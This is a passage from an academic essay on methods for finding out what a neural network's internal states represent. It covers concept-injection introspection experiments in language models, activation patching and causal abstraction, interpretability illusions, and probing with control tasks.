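Lindsey set four conditions for a report to show introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The model also must not learn of the state by reading its own output, since a model that keeps mentioning bread could infer from its text that the concept had been injected. A trial therefore counted only if the model claimed to detect something before it named the concept. Finally, the model must register the state internally and base its report on that, not just on an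 impulse to say "bread". Lindsey didn't demonstrate this last condition directly. He relied on asking a yes-or-no question, because an impulse to say "bread" doesn't by itself make a model answer "yes".

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, met the criteria on about 20% of trials when he injected the vector at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported an injection on 18% of 50 trials, so it didn't seem to be claiming detections just to talk about the concept.

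The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of that concept.

A method that produces an answer only one time in five could still be useful if those answers were correct. So for anyone interested in content, how models come to name the right concept matters more than how often they detect an injection.

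### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At each model's best layer, averaged over injection strengths, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. If Qwen's true false-alarm rate were 5%, it would still give none in 30 trials about one time in five.

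Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The models' wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to what the researchers had injected, one would expect near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". Qwen's wrong answers came about twelve words into its reply, while its correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the layers tested.

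Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They think the models name the right concept only because the vector steers them towards it. To test this, they stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt. Qwen reported injections almost as often as before, but when vectors were injected at later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often than before. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice something real about themselves and then make up the details.

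Even the detection rate may overstate what Qwen can detect. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether someone had injected a thought into another model as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on the layers where this didn't happen. At one of these, with a strong injection, Qwen still claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. It agreed on 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question, so some effect seems to remain, but part of the raw rate is a readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

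*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports the separation of noticing from naming. It traces detection in the open model Gemma3-27B to two groups of internal features. One group pushes the model towards answering "no" by default. An injected vector activates features in the other, earlier group, which suppress the first group and allow the model to answer "yes". Different vectors activate different early features, but these converge on the same later ones. Naming the concept depends on largely distinct mechanisms in later layers.

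Macar and colleagues also found that the ability comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Some of the assistant training may also hide the ability. When they removed the direction responsible for refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but the model also gave false alarms on 7.3% of control trials. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

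In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model can recover content. They added the vector only while the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, processed an earlier exchange whose words they had fixed in advance, and removed it before asking anything. Neither odd output from the model nor a continuing disturbance could therefore reveal the injection. With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

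In another test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. In the best condition, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise could not produce this pattern. However, these figures measure which answer the model favored at a layer near the end of the network, and the signal weakens before it reaches the output, so they show what information is available inside the model more than what it would report.

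Lederman and Mahowald object that the design doesn't distinguish recognising a concept from merely becoming more likely to choose it. The traces of a "death" vector may favour the entry for death on a list even if nothing in the model registers that the concept had been active. Two other results suggest caution. The model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights, so it doesn't seem to detect what they did to it. And in Llama-3.3-70B the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

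### When an accurate report isn't introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, which they call privileged access. The report must also come from a second-order state, one that represents something about another of the model's states.

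Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In one, Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to where the model's activations for them fell along some direction, showed the model labelled examples, and had it label new sentences. The model did well, but probably by picking up a pattern in the sentences rather than by reading its own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the word vectors that enter the network, before any layer has processed them. When they used an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common label.

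Concept injection passes the first condition, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections. Even when given a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell text manipulation from injection.

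This is good evidence that the models don't detect injection as such. It has less bearing on whether they can report content. A model told that it is obsessed with sushi is presumably in some state that concerns sushi. If it reports an injected thought about sushi, it is wrong about where the thought came from but may be right about its subject. Singh and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a genuine monitor might represent what is in a state without knowing the state's source.

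Their main argument is about the second condition. Imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector is longer than some threshold. It might detect injections very accurately, but it is only a trigger attached to a sentence. To show that a feature really represents something about the model's own processing, they ask for three further kinds of evidence:

1. The feature should generalise as its supposed content requires. A feature that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
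2. Later processing should use the feature as information about the model, for instance to express less confidence or to change what it does.
3. Researchers should be able to separate the content from the cue that triggers the feature. If the cue might be the vector's length, they should test long vectors without an intervention and interventions that leave the length normal.

Existing experiments partly meet these demands. The failure in the three-way test slightly favours the reading "my state is unusual", because we would expect a feature with that meaning to make a model mistake an obsessive prompt for an injection. Length can't be the whole cue, at least in the models tested. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise vectors of the same length as their concept vectors had almost no effect, and Lindsey needed unusually long random vectors to get any detections, and even then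 got only 9 in 100 trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to the second kind of evidence. He forced an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector afterwards had no such effect. The model's answer about whether an output was its own apparently depends on an earlier state. But as Lindsey suggests, the model may only be checking how well the word fits its earlier predictions, which it could do without representing those predictions as its own.

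Requiring all this before trusting a report raises the original question again, because to show that a monitoring feature is about the bread state, a researcher has to assign a content to that feature. The second demand also resembles a functional-role theory. Singh and colleagues leave the choice of theory open and treat their demands as evidence, not as a definition, which seems right. But researchers could not begin with a check on content that had to meet these demands first. Nobody requires this of people, and the letter experiment gave a reason to trust reports of running through the alphabet without first establishing that the participants had second-order representations of their thoughts.

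### Training models to put activations into words

Other researchers don't rely on a model's untrained ability to talk about itself. Lindsey describes methods in which researchers copy activations from one run into another whose prompt invites a description, such as "Sure, I'll summarize your message", and let the model continue. He says this in effect tricks the model into interpreting its own states without being aware of it. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained "Activation Oracles", models that answer questions about activation vectors. Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internal features and how those features affect one another.

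Singh and colleagues report that work of this kind finds that a model explains its own internals better than other models do. They don't think this shows introspection, because a model already computes in the space where its activations lie, while a different model must first learn to translate them.

For checking content, it doesn't much matter whether a decoder introspects, provided that its descriptions are right, but that is hard to verify. A decoder learns from activations paired with answers that some person or procedure has judged correct. If those answers describe the text the network was reading, training builds in the assumption that activations represent what the text is about. Like a probe, the decoder could then learn to say "horses" for a vector that responded only to fences, if the horses in its training data always stood behind fences.

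Training can make reports more consistent. Rivera and Africa trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect steering, and it did so 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues reply that such training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. A trained decoder has some independence when it goes beyond its training and gives an answer its makers didn't expect. Those are the interesting answers, but nobody has labels for them, so a researcher would need other evidence to tell a discovery from a mistake.

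### What a correct answer confirms

The same problem affects concept injection. Lindsey called his vector "bread" because he recorded it while the model was handling a request about bread, and because adding enough of it makes the model's replies turn to the subject of bread. Both are reasonable clues, but he is inferring the vector's content from a correlation and an effect. When the model then answers "bread", its answer matches his label, but the experiment can't show whether the label itself is wrong.

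Lindsey could well have been wrong that the vector represented bread. He recorded it just before the model began to talk about bread, so it might instead represent a plan to discuss bread, or the fact that the user had asked about it. The model would probably answer "bread" in each case. Lindsey accepts that his vectors may carry other meanings, and says it is hard to pin down what a vector "means" to a model.

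The model's report may not be independent of the label it agrees with. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the model names the concept correctly because the vector steers it towards the word. But the vector was labelled "bread" partly because it makes the model talk about bread, so the report would add no new evidence for the label. Detection is more independent of the label, but it doesn't show what the vector represents.

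People may know their own thoughts in a similar way. On some philosophical accounts, the judgement that I am thinking of a pink elephant contains the thought of a pink elephant, so the judgement is right because it reuses the content it describes. A model might likewise name bread by drawing on the state it is reporting, so a direct route from state to word isn't automatically a defect. But a vector that merely made the word "bread" more likely would produce the same answer, and we could tell the two cases apart only if we already knew whether the vector represented bread.

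Lindsey also injected vectors that nobody had labelled, including random ones and concept vectors with their signs reversed. The model then reported words such as "mirror", "water", "home" and "Pennsylvania". Because the vectors had no labels, these answers can't merely echo an experimenter's label, but nobody can say whether they are right either. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up.

Self-report does badly on the second condition of the standard reconstructed from Mendelovici's method, that a verdict must be able to contradict any theory. A model can give any answer, but these experiments count an answer that conflicts with the label as the model's mistake. Sometimes that is fair, because "apple" can't be the content of hundreds of different vectors, which is clear without trusting the labels. In less obvious cases, the scoring assumes what the vector represents, which the report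 was supposed to help establish. Self-report also lacks the separate reason for trust that the third condition requires, because no independent evidence yet supports it the way reaction times did in the letter study.

### An experiment without the flaw

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closer to an independent test, in a study that Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between refrigerators, according to randomly chosen weights on five attributes. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated from the models' later choices how much weight they gave each attribute, and separately asked the models to report this. The reports correlated with the estimates at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without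 this training, which could only guess at likely preferences, the correlation was about zero.

This study checked the models' reports against their behaviour, so it could have shown the reports to be wrong without assuming a label for an internal vector. As the researchers acknowledge, the models may have recalled stored facts about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they made it. The reports were also about how much an attribute counts in a choice, which is not the content of a state, but the design could be adapted to test reports about content.

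A test of content might start with a vector whose correlations fit two labels equally well. Researchers could train a model on text about an invented animal that always appears beside an invented plant, then find a vector that is active whenever the two appear. One group would inject this vector during one exchange, remove it as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, and then ask the model what the thought had been about. Some questions should be ones the model couldn't answer just from an impulse to say one of the names, such as whether the thing could move by itself. A second group, who hadn't seen the model's reports, would work out which conclusions and choices the vector affected in other tasks. Both groups would record their verdicts before comparing them, and repeat the procedure for many vectors, including random ones.

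If the reports regularly matched the second group's findings in cases that correlation had not settled, researchers would have some reason to trust reports about vectors that nobody could label. The match would be weaker evidence if the same bias in the model's later layers shaped both the reports and the behaviour. The second group would therefore need to use tasks that depend on the vector in as many different ways as possible, and to exclude anything the model says about its own thoughts.

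## Tests of functional role by intervention

Researchers can change an internal state in any network, including one that can't report on itself, and observe the effects. For networks, these experiments are the closest equivalent of Mendelovici's other method, which infers what a state represents from its effects on what someone believes, says and does. Networks suit this method better than people do in one respect. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that researchers can record and alter any activation in a network, limited only by computing resources, while nobody has this kind of access to a brain.

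### Role as evidence and role as constitution

A doctor who measures a patient's temperature at 39°C can conclude that the patient has a fever, because a fever is a high temperature. She may also suspect an infection, but the temperature is only evidence of one, and she could be wrong.

According to functional-role theories, the role of a direction *d* in a network constitutes its content. Mendelovici's method relies only on the weaker claim that role is evidence of content.

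Only the weaker claim, that functional role is evidence of content, can support a theory-independent method. Someone who thinks that role constitutes content, and who infers from the role of *d* that it represents horses, has derived the verdict from a theory of content. The experiment might be the same under both claims, but a complete and accurate account of the role could be wrong about the content only if role is merely evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions the view that role exhausts content without committing to it, so people who reject functional-role theories can still use the methods it describes.

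### Removing, adding and exchanging activations

The simplest test is ablation. If *d* represents horses and the network uses it to recognise them, removing *d* should make the network worse at recognising horses but not ships. If removing *d* has no effect, the network may still use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work on language models in which later components that are normally inactive took over when researchers removed an earlier one.

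Steering adds a multiple of *d* to the activations, as Lindsey did when he injected his "bread" vector. A state that represents horses should affect more than the word "horse". If a story mentions an unnamed animal in a field, steering along *d* should also make a language model more likely to write that the animal can carry a rider and less likely to write that it lays eggs. A direction that only raised the probability of one word would not have these other effects.

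Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and stores one component's activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

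This result is consistent with the component representing the Eiffel Tower, the city of Paris, or just the fact that the next word should be "Paris". To choose between these, the researcher could patch the same activations into a prompt that asks which country the Colosseum is in. The model should answer "France" if the component represents the tower or the city, but "Paris" if it represents only the next word.

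A researcher can also patch a single direction *d*. If *d* has length one, and *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> are the activations on the two prompts, the patched activations are *h*<sub>B</sub> + (*d* · *h*<sub>A</sub> − *d* · *h*<sub>B</sub>)*d*. This gives the second run the first run's score along *d* and leaves the rest of *h*<sub>B</sub> unchanged.

### A worked interchange

Patching, also called an interchange intervention, is most informative when the researcher has predicted what each exchange should do. Causal abstraction provides these predictions by comparing the network with a simple circuit that could perform the same task.

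*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. In the circuit, a variable *B*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and *B*<sub>2</sub> does the same for the faces. The circuit answers "yes" if *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are equal. Here is an exchange of *B*<sub>2</sub> between two inputs:

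| Run | Shapes | Faces | *B*<sub>1</sub> | *B*<sub>2</sub> | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | two squares | a smile and a frown | 1 | 0 | no |
| Source | a circle and a square | two smiles | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base, with *B*<sub>2</sub> from the source | two squares | a smile and a frown | 1 | 1 | yes |

The paper also describes a small hand-built network for this task. The inputs *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> stand for the two faces. One hidden unit computes max(0, *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>) and another computes max(0, *x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>), so both are zero only if the faces match. If a smile is coded as 1 and a frown as 0, the units are 1 and 0 in the base run and both 0 in the source run. Copying the source values into the base run changes the network's answer to "yes", as the circuit predicts.

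Neither input normally produces a "yes", so the patch can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer. This makes the exchange better evidence than the Eiffel Tower patch that the two units stand for whether the faces match. Researchers repeat the exchange for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network's behavior matches the circuit's prediction.

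In trained networks, the relevant states are harder to find. When Atticus Geiger and colleagues trained a network on this task, they could not match any set of its units to the circuit's variables, but they could after rotating the space of activations. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation until exchanges have the effects the circuit predicts. The search chooses directions because they pass the test, which raises the question of how strong the evidence from passing is.

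### A part with an effect that the whole lacks

Makelov and colleagues examined this problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They gave it text such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model favored the correct name, here "Mary", by odds of about 33 to 1 on average. Earlier research suggested that the model computes whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later parts use this position to find and copy the other name.

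If a direction represents the position of the repeated name, patching it between two texts that differ only in the order of "Mary" and "John" should make the model answer "John". Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for such a direction in one layer's residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. They also searched the hidden units of that layer's MLP, a block that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task.

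One measure of the patch's effect is how often it changed the answer. Another is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that it removed. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
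| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |

The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that can't affect later computation. In the MLP, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. If a direction works as its label suggests, removing its disconnected part should make no difference. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP. Patching one direction in the MLP also removed almost half of the preference, which is odd because patching the whole MLP removed none.

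Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore *x*, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0.

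Patching the direction halfway between the first two units from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit gives the same output. The score along the direction varies because the disconnected unit varies, and the patch transfers some of this variation to the dormant unit, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use.

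Several of the researchers who developed the search method disagree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that the MLP direction changed so few answers that the search failed there. They also object to measuring preference. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the preference but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in their paper, arguing that a model may spread a signal over several components, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes half of the preference. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the dispute isn't about the measurements.

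Wu and colleagues also argue that the control rejects good directions. Both sides agree that the third unit of the toy network carries the signal. But part of its direction is disconnected in the sense defined above, and without that part their patch from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8. This result seems to be a mistake, because they did not rescale the remaining part to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires. With rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the good direction passes. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled control, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction among its hidden units. The example therefore doesn't show that the control rejects good directions, but the control can't distinguish good directions from illusory ones in a network this simple.

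Their criticism of another experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues also searched for directions using a single pair of facts at a time. A direction found this way may only make the model return the source's answer, and we have no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

Whether "illusion" is the right word matters little for questions about content, because a state's psychological role is what it ordinarily does, and a patch can give a direction effects that it doesn't ordinarily have. Before using a patch as evidence that a direction represents the position of a name, a researcher should check that the direction makes a difference in unpatched runs. This check can separate a good candidate from a poor one, as it does with Makelov and colleagues' two directions.

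### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally redescribes a network's activations using only rotations and similar linear changes. With more freedom, a researcher can find almost any variable she likes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example based on the task with shapes and faces. A circuit computes whether the shapes match (*D*<sub>1</sub>), computes the final answer directly from all four inputs (*D*<sub>2</sub>), and outputs *D*<sub>2</sub>. It has no variable for whether the faces match. But *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> are equal exactly when the faces match, so a researcher free to define new variables can define one as "*D*<sub>1</sub> equals *D*<sub>2</sub>" and claim to have found it in the circuit.

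Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar objection to early accounts of computation decades ago. If there are few limits on how to match a physical system's states to the steps of a program, too many systems will count as running the program. Philosophers hoped that requiring the system to have the right causal structure would solve the problem.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this requirement isn't enough for neural networks. If the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, at least when the interventions swap activations between ordinary inputs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer could still lead to any output, and that the network has enough units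 in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

These assumptions make a match possible because a complicated enough map can do the computing that the researcher attributes to the network. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, the map can compute the value of any variable from it. If the layer can still lead to any output, the map can turn a changed value of the variable into activations that produce the desired answer.

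Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a two-name task much like the one studied in GPT-2. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the same order the second time or were reversed. They trained a map to find this variable in the middle layer and checked whether exchanging its value changed the model's answers as predicted.

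As a control, they ran the same search on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a flexible map, the exchanges worked in 100% of cases in random models of every size. Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but the flexible map also matched the algorithm to the smaller ones. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect before, during and after that time.

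Unlimited maps also succeeded on a random network that makes no use of the order of the names, so their success on the trained model doesn't show that its middle layer represents that order. They therefore fail the second condition of the standard, because a method that confirms every hypothesis can't contradict any theory.

Linear maps did better, coming close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's skill at the task. Limiting the search to linear maps assumes something about vehicles but not about what makes them represent anything, so the method still doesn't depend on a theory of content. But the assumption could be false. Some small networks that repeat sequences use a vector's direction to store which symbol occurs and its length to store the symbol's position, which a linear search would miss. Sutter and colleagues also found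 that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so these maps may do some of the computing too.

One reply is that the theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, not that a map learned from some examples will work for others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* likewise holds that the question of which maps to allow is best explored through generalisation and prediction. There is some support for this in Sutter and colleagues' results, where flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly when the test sentences contained only names the map hadn't been trained on. So besides an ordinary test set, researchers should use examples that differ from the training examples in ways that shouldn't matter if the label is right, and run the same search on a random network.

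### Swapping hot and cold

Even if researchers solved all these technical problems, roles inside a network would not fully settle what its states represent. Imagine a network that compares the temperatures of two cups. Two units, one for each cup, take values between 0 and 1, and a warmer cup produces a higher value. A third unit switches on if the first value is larger than the second, lighting a lamp labelled "the first cup is hotter".

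A second network could have exactly the same internal connections but reversed sensors, so that cold raises the values. Its third unit lights a lamp labelled "the first cup is colder". Both networks give correct answers. When the internal values are 0.8 and 0.2, the third unit is on in both networks, and lowering the first value to 0.1 switches it off in both. Every intervention on the internal units has the same internal effects in the two networks, so the results can't show whether a value of 0.8 represents hot or cold. Testing more complicated reasoning doesn't help. If one cup is hotter than a second, and the second is hotter than a third, then the first is hotter than the third, but the same inference is valid for "colder".

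The same thing happens in a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112. Yiling Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, uses their explanation of the network as an example of a well-supported claim about what a network computes, because they trained it on only 30% of the possible pairs, identified the procedure it uses for the others, and tested this explanation by ablation. Yet suppose that each state we take to represent a number instead represents twice that number, modulo 113. Every sum would still be right, since 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. Multiplying by any other number from 1 to 112 also works, so 112 ways of assigning numbers to the internal states fit the additions equally well.

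Mendelovici raises this difficulty for functional-role theories, and *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* credits her and Bourget with a proof that roles within a system don't determine its contents. The difficulty also affects the use of role as evidence of content, since internal roles that fit hot and cold equally well give no reason to prefer either.

The obvious remedy is to include the network's connections to the world. The two cup networks differ in what raises their internal values and in which lamp lights up, so including the sensors and lamps rules out the swap. Including only the inputs or only the outputs may not be enough. In the circuit for shapes and faces, comparing the two variables would still give the right answer if, for both, 1 meant that a pair differs and 0 that it matches. A researcher has to look at which inputs produce a 1 to find out that it means a match.

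This brings back a tracking theory if the unit represents heat partly because heat causes its activity. The resulting theory avoids the swap but faces mismatch cases again. If the connection with heat is only evidence of what the unit represents, the tracking theory does not return, and other evidence can outweigh the connection.

For example, suppose a weather network's sensor is a warm plate that cools faster in wind. A unit connected to it tracks how quickly the plate loses heat, not how cold the air is. But the network might use this unit to predict whether puddles will freeze, and wrongly predict ice on mild, windy days. Its predictions make more sense if the unit represents air temperature and sometimes misrepresents it. On a simple tracking theory, the unit represents heat loss, so this would be a mismatch case. So role tests can use a state's connections with the environment and still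 contradict a tracking theory, if researchers also look at how the network uses that state.

A further problem with language models is that researchers rely on their own knowledge of the language to interpret the outputs. If steering along a direction makes a model write "hot", the researcher understands the word because she speaks English. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* explicitly assumes that inputs and outputs already have contents, and addresses only how the states in between get theirs. A role test on a language model usually needs the same assumption, so it supports only a conditional conclusion, in this case that the direction probably represents heat if the model's words have their ordinary meanings. People with different theories of content could accept this conclusion even if they disagree about whether the model's words mean anything.

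### Does having a content require any particular role?

A state's functional role can be evidence of its content only if what the state does is connected to what it represents. Wu denies that any substantive connection follows from the content alone. On this view, if a state represents heat, it doesn't follow that the system can do anything in particular with that state unless one adds a theory of content.

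*Map Users and Mapmakers* is mainly about how much one can infer from a representation that a system already has and uses. Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both systems answer every question about the map correctly. They then receive reports on all 15 possible connections between six places in a new environment, but only one can turn the reports into a new map. So even perfect use of a map doesn't show that a system could have made one, and Wu proves a general version of this result.

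The proof assumes that the map has a content and a use, so it can't show that having a content requires no particular use. Wu presents the claim that no particular use is required as a drawback of remaining neutral between theories. On a functional-role theory, a state may have to support certain inferences to represent heat. On a teleological theory, other parts of the system may have to use the state, or to have used it in the past, and inferring a present ability from past use would require a further premise. Wu allows that such theories may imply a minimum use, but that minimum then comes from the theory.

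Not every theory of content requires a representation to be able to affect something else in the system. For example, the first hidden unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network always equals the input and affects nothing, but on a purely informational theory it still represents the input.

Another candidate is that a state must respond to what it represents. This can be false on teleological theories, because a damaged sensor may still have the function of indicating heat after it stops responding to heat. On a phenomenal intentionality theory, an experience of heat has its content because of what it is like, regardless of its causes and effects. One could combine the candidates by requiring that a state have effects, respond to something, have the right history, or be conscious. This requirement might be compatible with all the theories, but we could infer almost nothing from it about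 what to expect from a state that represents heat. These cases make Wu's claim plausible but don't prove it.

If Wu is right, a failed role test can't refute a label by itself. When ablating *d* doesn't change how a network treats horses, someone with an informational theory can still say that *d* represents horses and that the network doesn't use it. Harding's requirement that the system use the information would rule this out, but the requirement comes from philosophical work on representation.

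Functional role can still be evidence of what a state represents. Evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely, and people can learn from experience, without a theory, that role and content are connected, as they do when they compare behaviour with what they know from introspection. Nobody has such independent knowledge of what a network's states represent, so applying the method to networks relies on an analogy with people, and the analogy is weaker for systems that work very differently.

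Researchers could reduce this reliance by testing the method on states whose content rival theories agree about. Suppose a network's sensor responds only to temperature, training selected the unit connected to it for that reason, and later layers use the unit to make correct predictions about ice. Informational, teleological and functional-role theories should then all imply that the unit represents temperature. Researchers with no access to the sensor's design or the training history could try to identify what the unit represents by intervening on it. If they usually succeeded with many such units, they would have some reason to trust the method when the theories disagree. A defender of the phenomenal intentionality theory might still deny that the units represent anything, and could accept the results only as showing what the units would represent if they represented anything.

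## What probes show about content

Once a researcher has stored a network's activations, she can train any number of probes on them without running the network again. Probes therefore take less compute than interventions, and researchers often use them to choose which layers to intervene on. This can also tempt researchers to skip the interventions and treat a probe's score as enough to show what a state represents.

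### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for horses, a researcher runs labelled photographs through a network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The network's weights stay fixed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe a typical method for a property with two values. They subtract the average activations *m* from each example's activations *h* and compute the probability of the label as σ(*w* · (*h* − *m*)), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w*, which becomes the candidate direction for the property. They train on 70% of the examples and score the probe on the other 30%.

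A probe's score can be the share of answers it gets right or its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and scoring every example without the property above every example with it gives 0. Belinkov points out that any such score depends on the probe, the examples used to train and test it, the network, and the network's training data.

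A probe's high score on new examples shows that the property can be recovered from the network's activations. For example, someone who knew only the activations could usually work out whether a photograph contained a horse. This conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of content, but it also establishes little about content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers repeats the common objection that correlations are easy to find.

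*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a much stronger assumption behind some probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Researchers who probed BERT, an early language model, layer by layer used the scores to argue that it handles surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. But if the stronger assumption were true, a layer that only copied a photograph's pixels would represent horses, breeds, the weather and everything else a good enough classifier could work out from them.

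### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also learn to perform a task itself, even if the network doesn't represent the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how easily this happens. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "horse" might be tagged as an adverb throughout. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

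They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

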